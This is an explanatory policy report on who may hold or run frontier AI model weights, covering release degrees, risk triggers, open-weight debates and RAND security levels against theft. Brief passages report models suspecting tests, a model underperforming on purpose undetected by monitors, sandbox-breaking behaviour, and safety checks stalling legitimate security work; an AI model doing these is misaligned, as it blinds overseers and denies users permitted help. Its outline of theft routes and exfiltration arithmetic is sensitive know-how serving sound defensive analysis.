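# Criteria for deciding who may hold or run frontier AI model weights

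## What model weights are and what holding or running them means

An artificial intelligence (AI) model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter description of how to calculate with them. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and remove the protections its developer added. Governments and companies therefore have to decide which states, firms or groups may hold the weights, and which may run them. The decision matters most for frontier models. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, defined these in its study of weight security as models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time.

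### How training produces the weights

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are pieces about three quarters of a word long, and calculates which token is likely to come next. The calculation is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Strictly speaking, a weight is a number the model multiplies by and a bias is a number it adds, but RAND calls both "weights". They are also called "parameters". The architecture is the plan of the calculation, including how many layers it has, of what kind, and in what order. The weights and architecture make up the working model.

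Training usually starts from random values. A program gives the model a passage, compares its guess at the next token with the token that really follows, and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. It then moves each weight a little in that direction. In the simplest version the rule is

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where w is one weight, L is the size of the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as w grows, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. No engineer picks the values by hand.

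RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Inference, which means running the trained model to get answers, doesn't change the weights and costs far less. RAND estimated it at under $0.005 per thousand tokens, or less than $5 for about 750,000 words. Anyone who obtains the weights avoids the training cost and pays only for inference.

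The weights can also change after the developer has finished. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, normally on a much smaller set of examples, and it can add ability without enlarging the file. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its developer made by further training Kimi K3, has the same number of parameters as Kimi K3 but scores 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, noted in its 2024 report on open weights that such customisation takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch.

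Fine-tuning can also remove some safeguards. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Others are separate programs that filter requests and answers or watch accounts for suspicious use. Someone with a copy of the weights can train away the refusals and run the model without the separate programs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

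### What else a holder needs

The size of the file is the number of parameters times the space each one takes. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte (eight bits) each, such as Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Storing each parameter less precisely makes the file smaller. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, puts a successor with the same number of parameters at about 2 terabytes with 16 bits per parameter and about 594 gigabytes with four. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, mostly at four bits, and its file is roughly 1.56 terabytes according to the chipmaker AMD (2026). RAND expected frontier models to keep growing, which would make unauthorised copying easier to notice. Compression works against that growth in file size,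 at least for the open models whose sizes anyone can check.

Besides the weights file, RAND names only computing power for inference and the architecture as prerequisites for abusing a model. It considers the architecture a minor obstacle, since an engineer can remember it and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

Computing power is a more serious hurdle. A large model needs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once, with enough fast memory between them to hold the whole file. The smallest set-up for the eight-bit Kimi K2 in vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Instruct* guide is 16 of NVIDIA's H800 or H200 chips. Kimi K3 runs on eight newer chips, though it barely fits, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). These are the minimums for a single running copy. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025)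 describes using 128 H200s to serve Kimi K2 at scale. Every such installation also needs electricity and cooling, which a small group has to rent but a state or cloud company already has.

RAND's short list leaves out software and staff. vLLM is a free program for running models, and its developers had to redesign its memory management and write new low-level chip code before Kimi K3 ran well. They published the result, so others can now start the model with one command. Someone who stole a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, would find no public software fitted to it and would have to employ people who could write some. That would delay a small group for a long time, and a capable state much less.

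### Actors and roles

Three kinds of actor may ask for a frontier model. A state has armed forces and police, and it can compel firms on its territory. A firm answers to its owners and to the laws of the places where it operates. A group is any other set of people acting together, from a university laboratory or a charity to a criminal gang.

A person or organisation can have one or more of four roles. The holder has a usable copy of the weights. The operator runs the model and sets its safeguards, whether or not it owns the weights. The host owns the data centre where the weights are stored or run. The user sends requests and receives answers without receiving the weights. A company that trains a model and serves it from its own buildings is holder, operator and host at once, but these roles are often split between organisations. *Beyond Release* (2025) found that both the developers and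 outside companies offered API access to GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are closed models. For Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published, it listed API access only through outside companies. A decision that names a "recipient" without specifying its role leaves unclear whether the recipient may hold the weights, run the model, host it or only use it.

### Degrees of control

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges releases on a scale from closed services to fully open systems, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar scale. Separating hosting and operating as well gives six degrees, which helps when deciding who may hold the weights.

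Using a model through a service gives the user the least control. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that such a user can sometimes do a great deal with the model but never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The developer can refuse a request, slow a user down, keep records, close an account or cut off all users at once. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic withdrew both from all users. Some of a model's capabilities can still escape the developer's control, because a user can train another model on its answers (distillation).

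Customers can also fine-tune a model through a service without receiving the file. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on its own computers, and the customer uses the altered model through the service. The developer can inspect the examples first and reject harmful ones, as *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) observes, and it can withdraw the altered model later. Inspection can fail. The NTIA cites research in which fine-tuning through a service removed GPT-4's trained refusals.

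Hosting weights that another party controls is harder to classify. The host can cut the power or end the contract, and its own government can give it orders. Whether it can also copy the weights depends on how they are protected. Encryption protects weights on a disk, but ordinary chips must decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the machine may be able to read them then. Confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from the machine's owner during use, is meant to close this gap. RAND listed it among its urgent recommendations but called it harder to implement than the others. The developer can withhold the decryption keys or delete its files, provided it still has access to the machines.

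An operator decides who may log in, which filters run and what records to keep. If the operator is not the developer, the developer may be unable to see how the model is used. Anthropic said it was in this position in April 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court it could not see into its models or shut them down once the Pentagon had deployed them. *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said it cannot manipulate Claude on classified military networks. Anthropic made these statements as a litigant, in its own interest and before the government had replied, so they are weaker evidence than an independent inspection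 would be. If they are true, the developer can only rely on its contract and refuse to supply the next model.

Holding a usable copy means having the file in a form that runs, along with any key needed to decrypt it. The holder can do everything an operator can, and can also fine-tune the model without oversight, make more copies and pass them on. The developer can no longer control the copy by technical means and has only legal ones, such as a suit for breach of contract or a court order against a data centre. These have some value. The NTIA observes that large and heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, so a model's size and use can affect how well takedown requests work. Legal measures do little against a foreign state with its own data centres.

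When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them becomes a holder. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 under its own licence (Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*). The NTIA calls licence conditions hard to enforce, and removing the file from a website does not delete copies already downloaded. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central party that could take the file down. Publication also has large benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to the developer, and speakers of a language that the developer neglected can fine-tune the model for it.

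Danger does not always increase from one of the six degrees to the next. A user of a very capable service with weak filters may be able to do more harm than the holder of an old model. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) distinguishes the part of a model that someone can reach, what that person may do with it, and who the person is. It also warns against assuming that effects rise in a straight line with openness.

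### The criteria and the difficulty behind them

Five criteria bear on whether an actor should hold or run a frontier model. The first is secure handling, which guards against a thief taking the weights and using them without safeguards; RAND grades it in five security levels. The second is accident prevention, which covers serious unintended damage, such as damage from a model that acts outside the limits its operator set. The third is stable control, which matters because a coup, bankruptcy or takeover can hand the weights to someone nobody vetted. The fourth is protection against corruption, which is meant to stop leaders or insiders from turning the model against the people it should serve or secretly altering it; RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the results of altered weights. The fifth is dispersed control, which keeps a single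 holder from gaining so much power that no one else can check it. Dispersed control conflicts with secure handling, since every additional holder is another place from which the weights can leak.

A decision under any of these criteria is hard to reverse, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a holder who deletes one copy cannot easily prove that no others exist. RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model's weights and a second, more debatable one. The press reports it cites concern models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of published weights as spreading internationally and irreversibly. A copy keeps working after better models appear, though it loses some of its importance.

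This seems to favour refusing in doubtful cases, since a regulator who refuses today can usually agree next year. But Kembery and colleagues warn that over-restriction can centralise power and hold back safety research, and they report experts who think that this, too, could be difficult to reverse. The regulator also cannot count on having good evidence when deciding. Most research on what these models can do uses models already released, as the NTIA noted, so the evidence that would justify a restriction may arrive only after the weights are out.

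## Which models need a test of their holder

Most AI models do little harm no matter who holds them, and vetting everyone who downloads one would cost a great deal for almost no gain in safety. A regulator therefore needs a trigger, a rule for deciding which models require a test of their holder. Three candidates are the computing power used in training, the dangerous capabilities that tests reveal, and marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what is already available.

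### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training. A common estimate for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in training. Guessing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the weights takes about four more. A model that uses one trillion parameters per token therefore passes 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

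The developer chooses N and D before training starts, so a regulator can know in advance whether a model will exceed a compute threshold. No other trigger gives that much warning. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. The tenfold gap suggests that no one knew much about where danger begins. A US export rule of January 2025 applied the 10^26 threshold to the weights themselves, but the Commerce Department formally rescinded it in November 2026 and said it had never been in force in practice, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

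Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date, because developers learn to get more from each operation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, uses a threefold yearly gain in efficiency as an illustration. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations would need about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A threshold of 10^26 would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Distillation can also keep a capable model under the threshold, because the count for the new model leaves out the operations used to train the model it learned from. Compute is still an easy way to decide which developers must test their models, but it is a poor basis for deciding who may hold the resulting weights.

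### Measured capability

A capability trigger is a developer's promise to add certain protections if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show three such triggers in use.

| Level | What the model must be able to do | Developer's finding | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
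| OpenAI: Critical (cyber) | Either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal alone | GPT-6 Astra reaches it | General release with stronger safeguards; advanced cyber work only for a small group at first |
| Anthropic: CB-1 (known chemical or biological weapons) | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Anthropic assumes that Mythos 5.1 reaches it | Live filters, exemptions for vetted users, controls against theft of the weights |
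| Anthropic: CB-2 (new chemical or biological weapons) | Stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Mythos 5.1 falls short | Wider limits on sensitive biology research, as a precaution |

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It confirmed the level on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 severe, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra gained control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser and give an ordinary account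 full control of a hardened operating system.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it covers only one browser and one operating system. In summarizing the finding, OpenAI refers to many well-protected systems, a broader claim that readers of the announcement have to take on trust.

The finding changed how OpenAI handled the weights as well as how it served the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff may use it. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more often. Astra refused 91.5% of the company's test attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure describes the model while OpenAI runs it, so the encryption matters more to the question of who holds Astra.

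Anthropic's evidence on biology is less clear. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about obtaining a pathogen, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a virology quiz with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It did worse at designing DNA fragments to evade screening by DNA synthesis companies, meeting every criterion for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that the model reaches CB-1, but protects the model as though it does.

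For CB-2, biology experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 matches a world-leading specialist. Another exercise came closer to the threshold. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant-disease specialists from those without, and the best team of generalists beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. That verdict is defensible because the plant specialists were not world leaders, but the exercise shows that the model made up for missing expertise.

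The requirements a threshold places on the holder depend on the policy attached to it. For the whole industry, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft at CB-1 and security close to the fourth of RAND's five levels at CB-2. Anthropic commits to less in its own plan for CB-2, which is to extend CB-1-strength protections to more uses and share policy advice with governments, because it says it cannot commit alone to the industry standard. A regulator who borrows a developer's threshold should check whether the developer has agreed to follow its recommendation for the industry or only its own plan.

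Developers can also rewrite their thresholds. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. The threshold had concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but it now requires that a model replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification. In June it judged that Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, yet it kept the model below CB-2. That decision would probably have been harder to defend under the old wording.

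The tests have their own weaknesses. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, noted that the decision depended on tests that need a lot of human work. A regulator could hardly repeat those for every fine-tuned version of an open model. A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because models may behave differently when they detect a test, or do badly on purpose. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, said they suspected they were being tested more often than its other recent models did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI found that Astra, when told to do badly on purpose, could do so without its monitors noticing.

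For a decision about weights, testers should also test a version of the model without trained refusals, since a holder can remove those refusals. Anthropic used such versions in much of its biology testing.

### Marginal risk

A capability level describes a model in isolation. If a criminal can already download something just as good, keeping one more copy from them achieves little. The marginal risk of a release is

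R(with the release) − R(without it)

where R is the expected harm, given every other tool and defence that exists.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) divides this comparison into six steps. The assessor names a specific threat, estimates the risk without open models, lists existing defences, gathers evidence of the risk open models add, considers how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Phishing shows why existing defences matter. A model can write a convincing phishing email, but spam filters and browser warnings work against such emails whoever writes them.

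How much capability a model adds depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was only modestly more capable in biology than Mythos 5 and Opus 5. That comparison would be the wrong basis for deciding whether to publish its weights, because Anthropic hasn't published the weights of any of the three. An attacker who wants a model without filters has to start from the best one available for download, so the assessor should use that model as the baseline.

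A baseline that moves with every release causes a different problem. Suppose that R₀ is the risk before any release and R₁, R₂ and so on are the risks after each one. The marginal risks add up as

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

A regulator looking at releases one at a time might approve ten that each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, even though together they add ten points. One remedy is to compare each model with a fixed baseline as well as the current one. Anthropic does something similar in a footnote to its CB-2 definition, suggesting a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the company's decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

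None of the three triggers is enough alone. Compute can identify which models to test, and capability tests can show which of those are dangerous. Marginal risk then shows whether controlling who holds them would still make a difference.

### The case for open weights

In 2024, assessments of marginal risk mostly favoured openness. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they described benefits for innovation, competition, transparency and the spread of decision-making power. The NTIA's report that year advised the US government to monitor open weights but not restrict them for now, because the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Both judgements predate any model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level, so the findings have dated more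 than the marginal-risk method.

The fullest recent statement from industry is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, after a delay, OpenAI. The letter's arguments need an answer, even though it contains no measurements and many of its signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models.

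One of them is scrutiny. The signatories say closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while a wide community can examine open ones and find their flaws. They compare this with open-source software. The comparison works for flaws that harm a model's own users, who have good reason to install a corrected version, but it works badly for dangerous capabilities because an attacker will keep the old version.

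Defenders do need models comparable to those of attackers, as the signatories also argue, but they don't always need the weights. Mozilla used successive Claude models to find bugs in its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. Customers of Anthropic's business service can have Mythos scan their code even if they haven't passed the company's vetting for direct use. Service access does have a drawback that holding the weights would avoid. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work.

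The letter's strongest arguments concern competition and independence. Open weights let firms compete to run the same model and let a customer keep its data and its adapted model when it changes supplier. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed that a service can disappear suddenly. Yet Microsoft and the other signatories advise organisations to save frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and use smaller, specialised ones elsewhere. If they are right, most of these benefits come from models that would not meet any capability trigger, so a narrow restriction would preserve most of the benefits.

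Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that Chinese open models are gaining American customers because they are cheap and good enough. An American restriction on models no better than the Chinese ones would reduce American developers' sales and prevent little harm. Restricting a model well ahead of them would have more effect.

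### The case for restriction

The argument for restricting weights is that they cannot be recalled once released and that their safeguards are easy to remove. Microsoft and its co-signatories concede the first point and add that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

A company that offers a model as a service can still act after something goes wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. This is the company's own account. If the scientists had been running the model on their own machines, no developer could have cut them off.

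An operator can also start with strict rules and loosen them later, which a developer cannot do after publishing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic cut blocks across its products by about another 55% compared with Fable 5.1, and it says the protection is as robust as before.

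Marginal risk also limits this argument. Once an equally capable open model exists, refusing access to the closed one mainly inconveniences honest users, so how much a restriction can achieve depends on how long that takes. Closed weights can also be stolen. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic postponed training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect its weights better, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If restricted weights are stolen, the people the restriction was meant to exclude will have them, while everyone else still won't.

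On balance, open release is the better default for a model that falls below the capability levels or adds little to the models anyone can already download. A model that reaches one of those levels and is clearly ahead of open models needs a test of its holder. By that standard, Astra needs one because of its cyber capabilities. The case for Mythos 5.1 is strong but less certain, because Anthropic is unsure whether the model reaches CB-1.

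### Whether the applicant needs the weights

Many applicants want to use a model but don't need a copy of its weights. Toby Shevlane drew this distinction in *Structured Access* (2022), when OpenAI was already offering GPT-3 through a service. He proposed that developers let people interact with a model while keeping the model itself under their control. This requires limits on what users may do and barriers that stop them from getting around those limits by altering or reverse-engineering the model. Shevlane thought cloud services were better for this than software on the user's own machine, where such barriers are harder to maintain.

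According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. A biologist who passes the company's vetting can get more help from the same model without receiving the weights. The scanning product that Mozilla's peers can buy limits access further, since it does a particular job for customers without giving them direct access to Mythos.

A regulator can therefore ask applicants what they need to do that they couldn't do by using the model through a service. Wanting to adapt the model is often a weak reason, because some developers let customers fine-tune models on the developer's computers. Academic or safety research may be a better reason, since some studies need to read or change the numbers inside the model, though a developer can let researchers do this on its own machines. Anthropic already arranges for outside evaluators to test versions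 of its models with and without harmlessness training.

An organisation with confidential data may not need its own copy of a frontier model. A hospital that is not allowed to send records abroad could use a service in a local data centre, or a smaller open model if that is adequate. A military network with no outside connection needs a copy on site, but the network's owner does not need to be able to extract the weights in usable form.

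Fear of being cut off is the reason for wanting to hold the weights that is hardest to dismiss. A contract may promise continuous service, but the developer's government can order the developer to stop providing it. A hospital or power company can reduce this risk by keeping a second supplier or an older open model in reserve. A state that wants the most capable model for its own defence may find neither acceptable, and it can end its dependence on the developer only by holding the weights itself.

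Offering a model only as a service is also an imperfect protection. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the attempts in OpenAI's own test, and the operator gains the power to decide whose work counts as legitimate. These are reasons to supervise operators, but they rarely justify giving an applicant the weights, because a holder would be free of the refusals and would judge its own users' work with less oversight.

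## Judging whether a holder can prevent theft

An applicant with a good reason to hold the weights is still a poor choice if it can't protect them from theft. Much of the work on judging this risk starts from RAND's 2024 study of weight security, led by Sella Nevo. The team interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and worked out what it would take to stop increasingly capable attackers.

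### How RAND grades attackers and defences

RAND's study lists 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing staff logins, breaking the access control system, going around that system, exploiting weaknesses specific to AI, intercepting data or reaching closed networks, gaining physical access, compromising suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people. Twelve of the 38 involve physical access or recruiting or pressuring people, so a firm with excellent software defences can still lose its weights if someone bribes an engineer. RAND warns that extra spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another.

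RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, and each level includes everything required at the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of research secrets, uses the same classes.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Size of one operation | Main measures added |
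|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Encrypted weights, limited and logged access, two-step login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, hardware login keys, outside review, a response team on call at all hours |
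| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | A few central copies, interfaces that make copying hard, multi-party approval, staff screening, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Physically separate storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
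| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | A fully isolated network or sealed special-purpose hardware, no one working alone, eight independent layers |

An independent layer is a defence that the security team expects to hold even if all the others fail. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of any layer as a failure of the whole system.

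To assign defences to levels, the experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic security. Bribing or persuading an employee scored 1 for the two weakest classes, 4 for the next two and 5 for the strongest. Getting a trained agent hired scored 1 for the three weakest classes, 3 for the next and 5 for the strongest. RAND generally put a defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters. A holder that claims SL3 must therefore be ready for bribery, and one that claims SL4 must also be ready for agents among its recruits.

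Even the lowest score leaves room for trouble, because it describes a single operation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of ten independent attempts has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If each has a 5% chance, it is 40%. RAND's scoring counts a useful step towards the weights as a success, so these figures are not the chance that the weights are stolen. But because repeated attempts make a success more likely, a holder that expects many attackers needs several layers of defence.

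The biggest jump for most organisations is from SL2 to SL3. SL2 is mostly good ordinary practice and does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A regulator that accepts SL2 for a dangerous model therefore has to trust every employee who has access.

### How long a theft over the network takes

The size of the weights gives their defender an advantage that the owner of a password list doesn't have. A file of S bytes leaving over a connection of B bits per second takes

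t = 8 × S / B

seconds. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second link it is gone in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If the holder caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the same theft takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The security team then has three months to notice it.

An assessor should check two conditions before relying on those 93 days. First, the cap has to limit the combined traffic on every connection out of the machines that hold the weights. If four data centres each have a copy and their own one-megabit cap, a thief inside all four can take a quarter of the file from each and finish in 23 days. Second, someone has to be watching for leaks, because even a slow one will succeed if nobody notices it.

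The thief may not need the whole terabyte. According to RAND, a model often still works well with four bits per weight, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. RAND advises defenders to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory. A tenfold reduction would cut the 93 days to about nine.

RAND's own example of a cap for SL4 is much tighter, at 5% of the weights' size per year across all connections, enforced by hardware such as low-bandwidth cables. For a one-terabyte model, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second. A cap of one megabit per second would allow nearly four terabytes a year, almost 80 times as much. A thief who needed only 100 gigabytes would take two years under the 5% cap.

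Limits on outbound bandwidth also restrict answers to users, which leave by the same route. At about four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries roughly 30,000 tokens a second, while 13 kilobits per second carries about 400, enough for eight people receiving 50 tokens a second each. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. A research site or a small government installation could operate under a tight cap far more easily than a public service could.

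A cap on network traffic does not stop someone who carries a disk or server out of the building, an insider who can raise the limit or authorise another copy, or a customer who trains a rival model on the model's answers. An assessor should also add up the allowances given to individual users. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take one gigabyte a month out of a protected system, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could remove 600 gigabytes in a year.

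### Checking a claimed level

An assessor can start with a list of every copy of the weights, including backups, checkpoints and compressed versions, and then search for copies missing from the list. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, public service, and installations on another organisation's premises. At SL3, each new copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. If the holder installs the model for customers, each site must also meet the required level, because a thief can target the weakest one.

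The number of people with access to the weights also matters. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows at most 20 people to make copies of the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them under output limits. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces ease this conflict, because a researcher who can send inputs and see results but cannot read the weight file is a much smaller risk than one who can.

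The size of the security team is also easy to check. RAND expects at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger, at SL3, and about 100 people at SL4, including at least ten with direct experience of attacks by capable states. Most university laboratories and small companies could not meet either figure on their own, but they could still use the weights on a larger holder's machines.

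To judge isolation, the assessor should ask for the results of the holder's own attempts to get data out. For SL4, RAND recommends running a program inside the protected system that continually tries to contact the outside world, and having a team look for exits by hand. RAND also suspected that standard cloud services could not meet its SL4 storage rules, though a more specialised service might. An applicant that rents ordinary cloud machines and claims SL4 should have to explain how it meets those rules.

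Suppliers need checking too. At SL2 the holder's security team reviews every new supplier, and at SL3 any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the holder. The requirements are harder to meet at SL4, where someone must audit the source code of all hardware used on devices. RAND described network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap, and thought popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict review because it depends on so many other programs.

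Staff vetting at SL3 includes background checks for all employees and further screening every six months for those with access to the weights. The assessor should also look at the owners, since an investor can use financial pressure to get access. RAND adds investor vetting at SL4.

All of these checks concern thieves from outside the holder's own government. In its analysis of states, RAND mostly assumes a foreign service working in secret, but it warns that organisations will find it significantly harder to secure weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. For an applicant in such a country, good scores on the other checks are weak evidence that it can stop the most likely thief, the country's own intelligence services.

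### Why a test is better evidence than a certificate

A certificate shows that an auditor found certain controls in place, within a certain scope, on a certain date. It does not show that those controls would stop an attacker. RAND gives the example of a program that meets SLSA, a standard for tracing where software comes from, but relies on other programs that don't. The standard also does not rule out malicious code from the supplier itself. RAND describes its own benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a certificate of "SL3 compliance" would give them a status that RAND does not claim.

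In an attack test, skilled people try to reach the weights, and the result depends on who they are and what the holder gives them. For SL3, RAND wants an elite outside team with substantial funding, the system's design and code, and employee logins so that it can act as an insider. A two-week test from outside without logins would be closer to an SL2 attack. SL4 testers should have experience with foreign intelligence services. No ordinary test can reproduce an SL5 attack, in which 1,000 specialists work for years, so the evidence for an SL5 claim would have to come largely from the design.

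If testers find no way in, the defences may be strong or the testers may have been weak. The most informative report describes what the testers broke, how far they got, whether anyone noticed and how long the repair took. A regulator should ask for that report and choose the testers, or at least approve them.

### What known leaks show

Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them in February 2023. About a week later someone posted the file for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer. Both leaks seem to have come through recipients the developer had approved, without anyone breaking into the developer's systems. A regulator takes on the same risk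 with each new holder.

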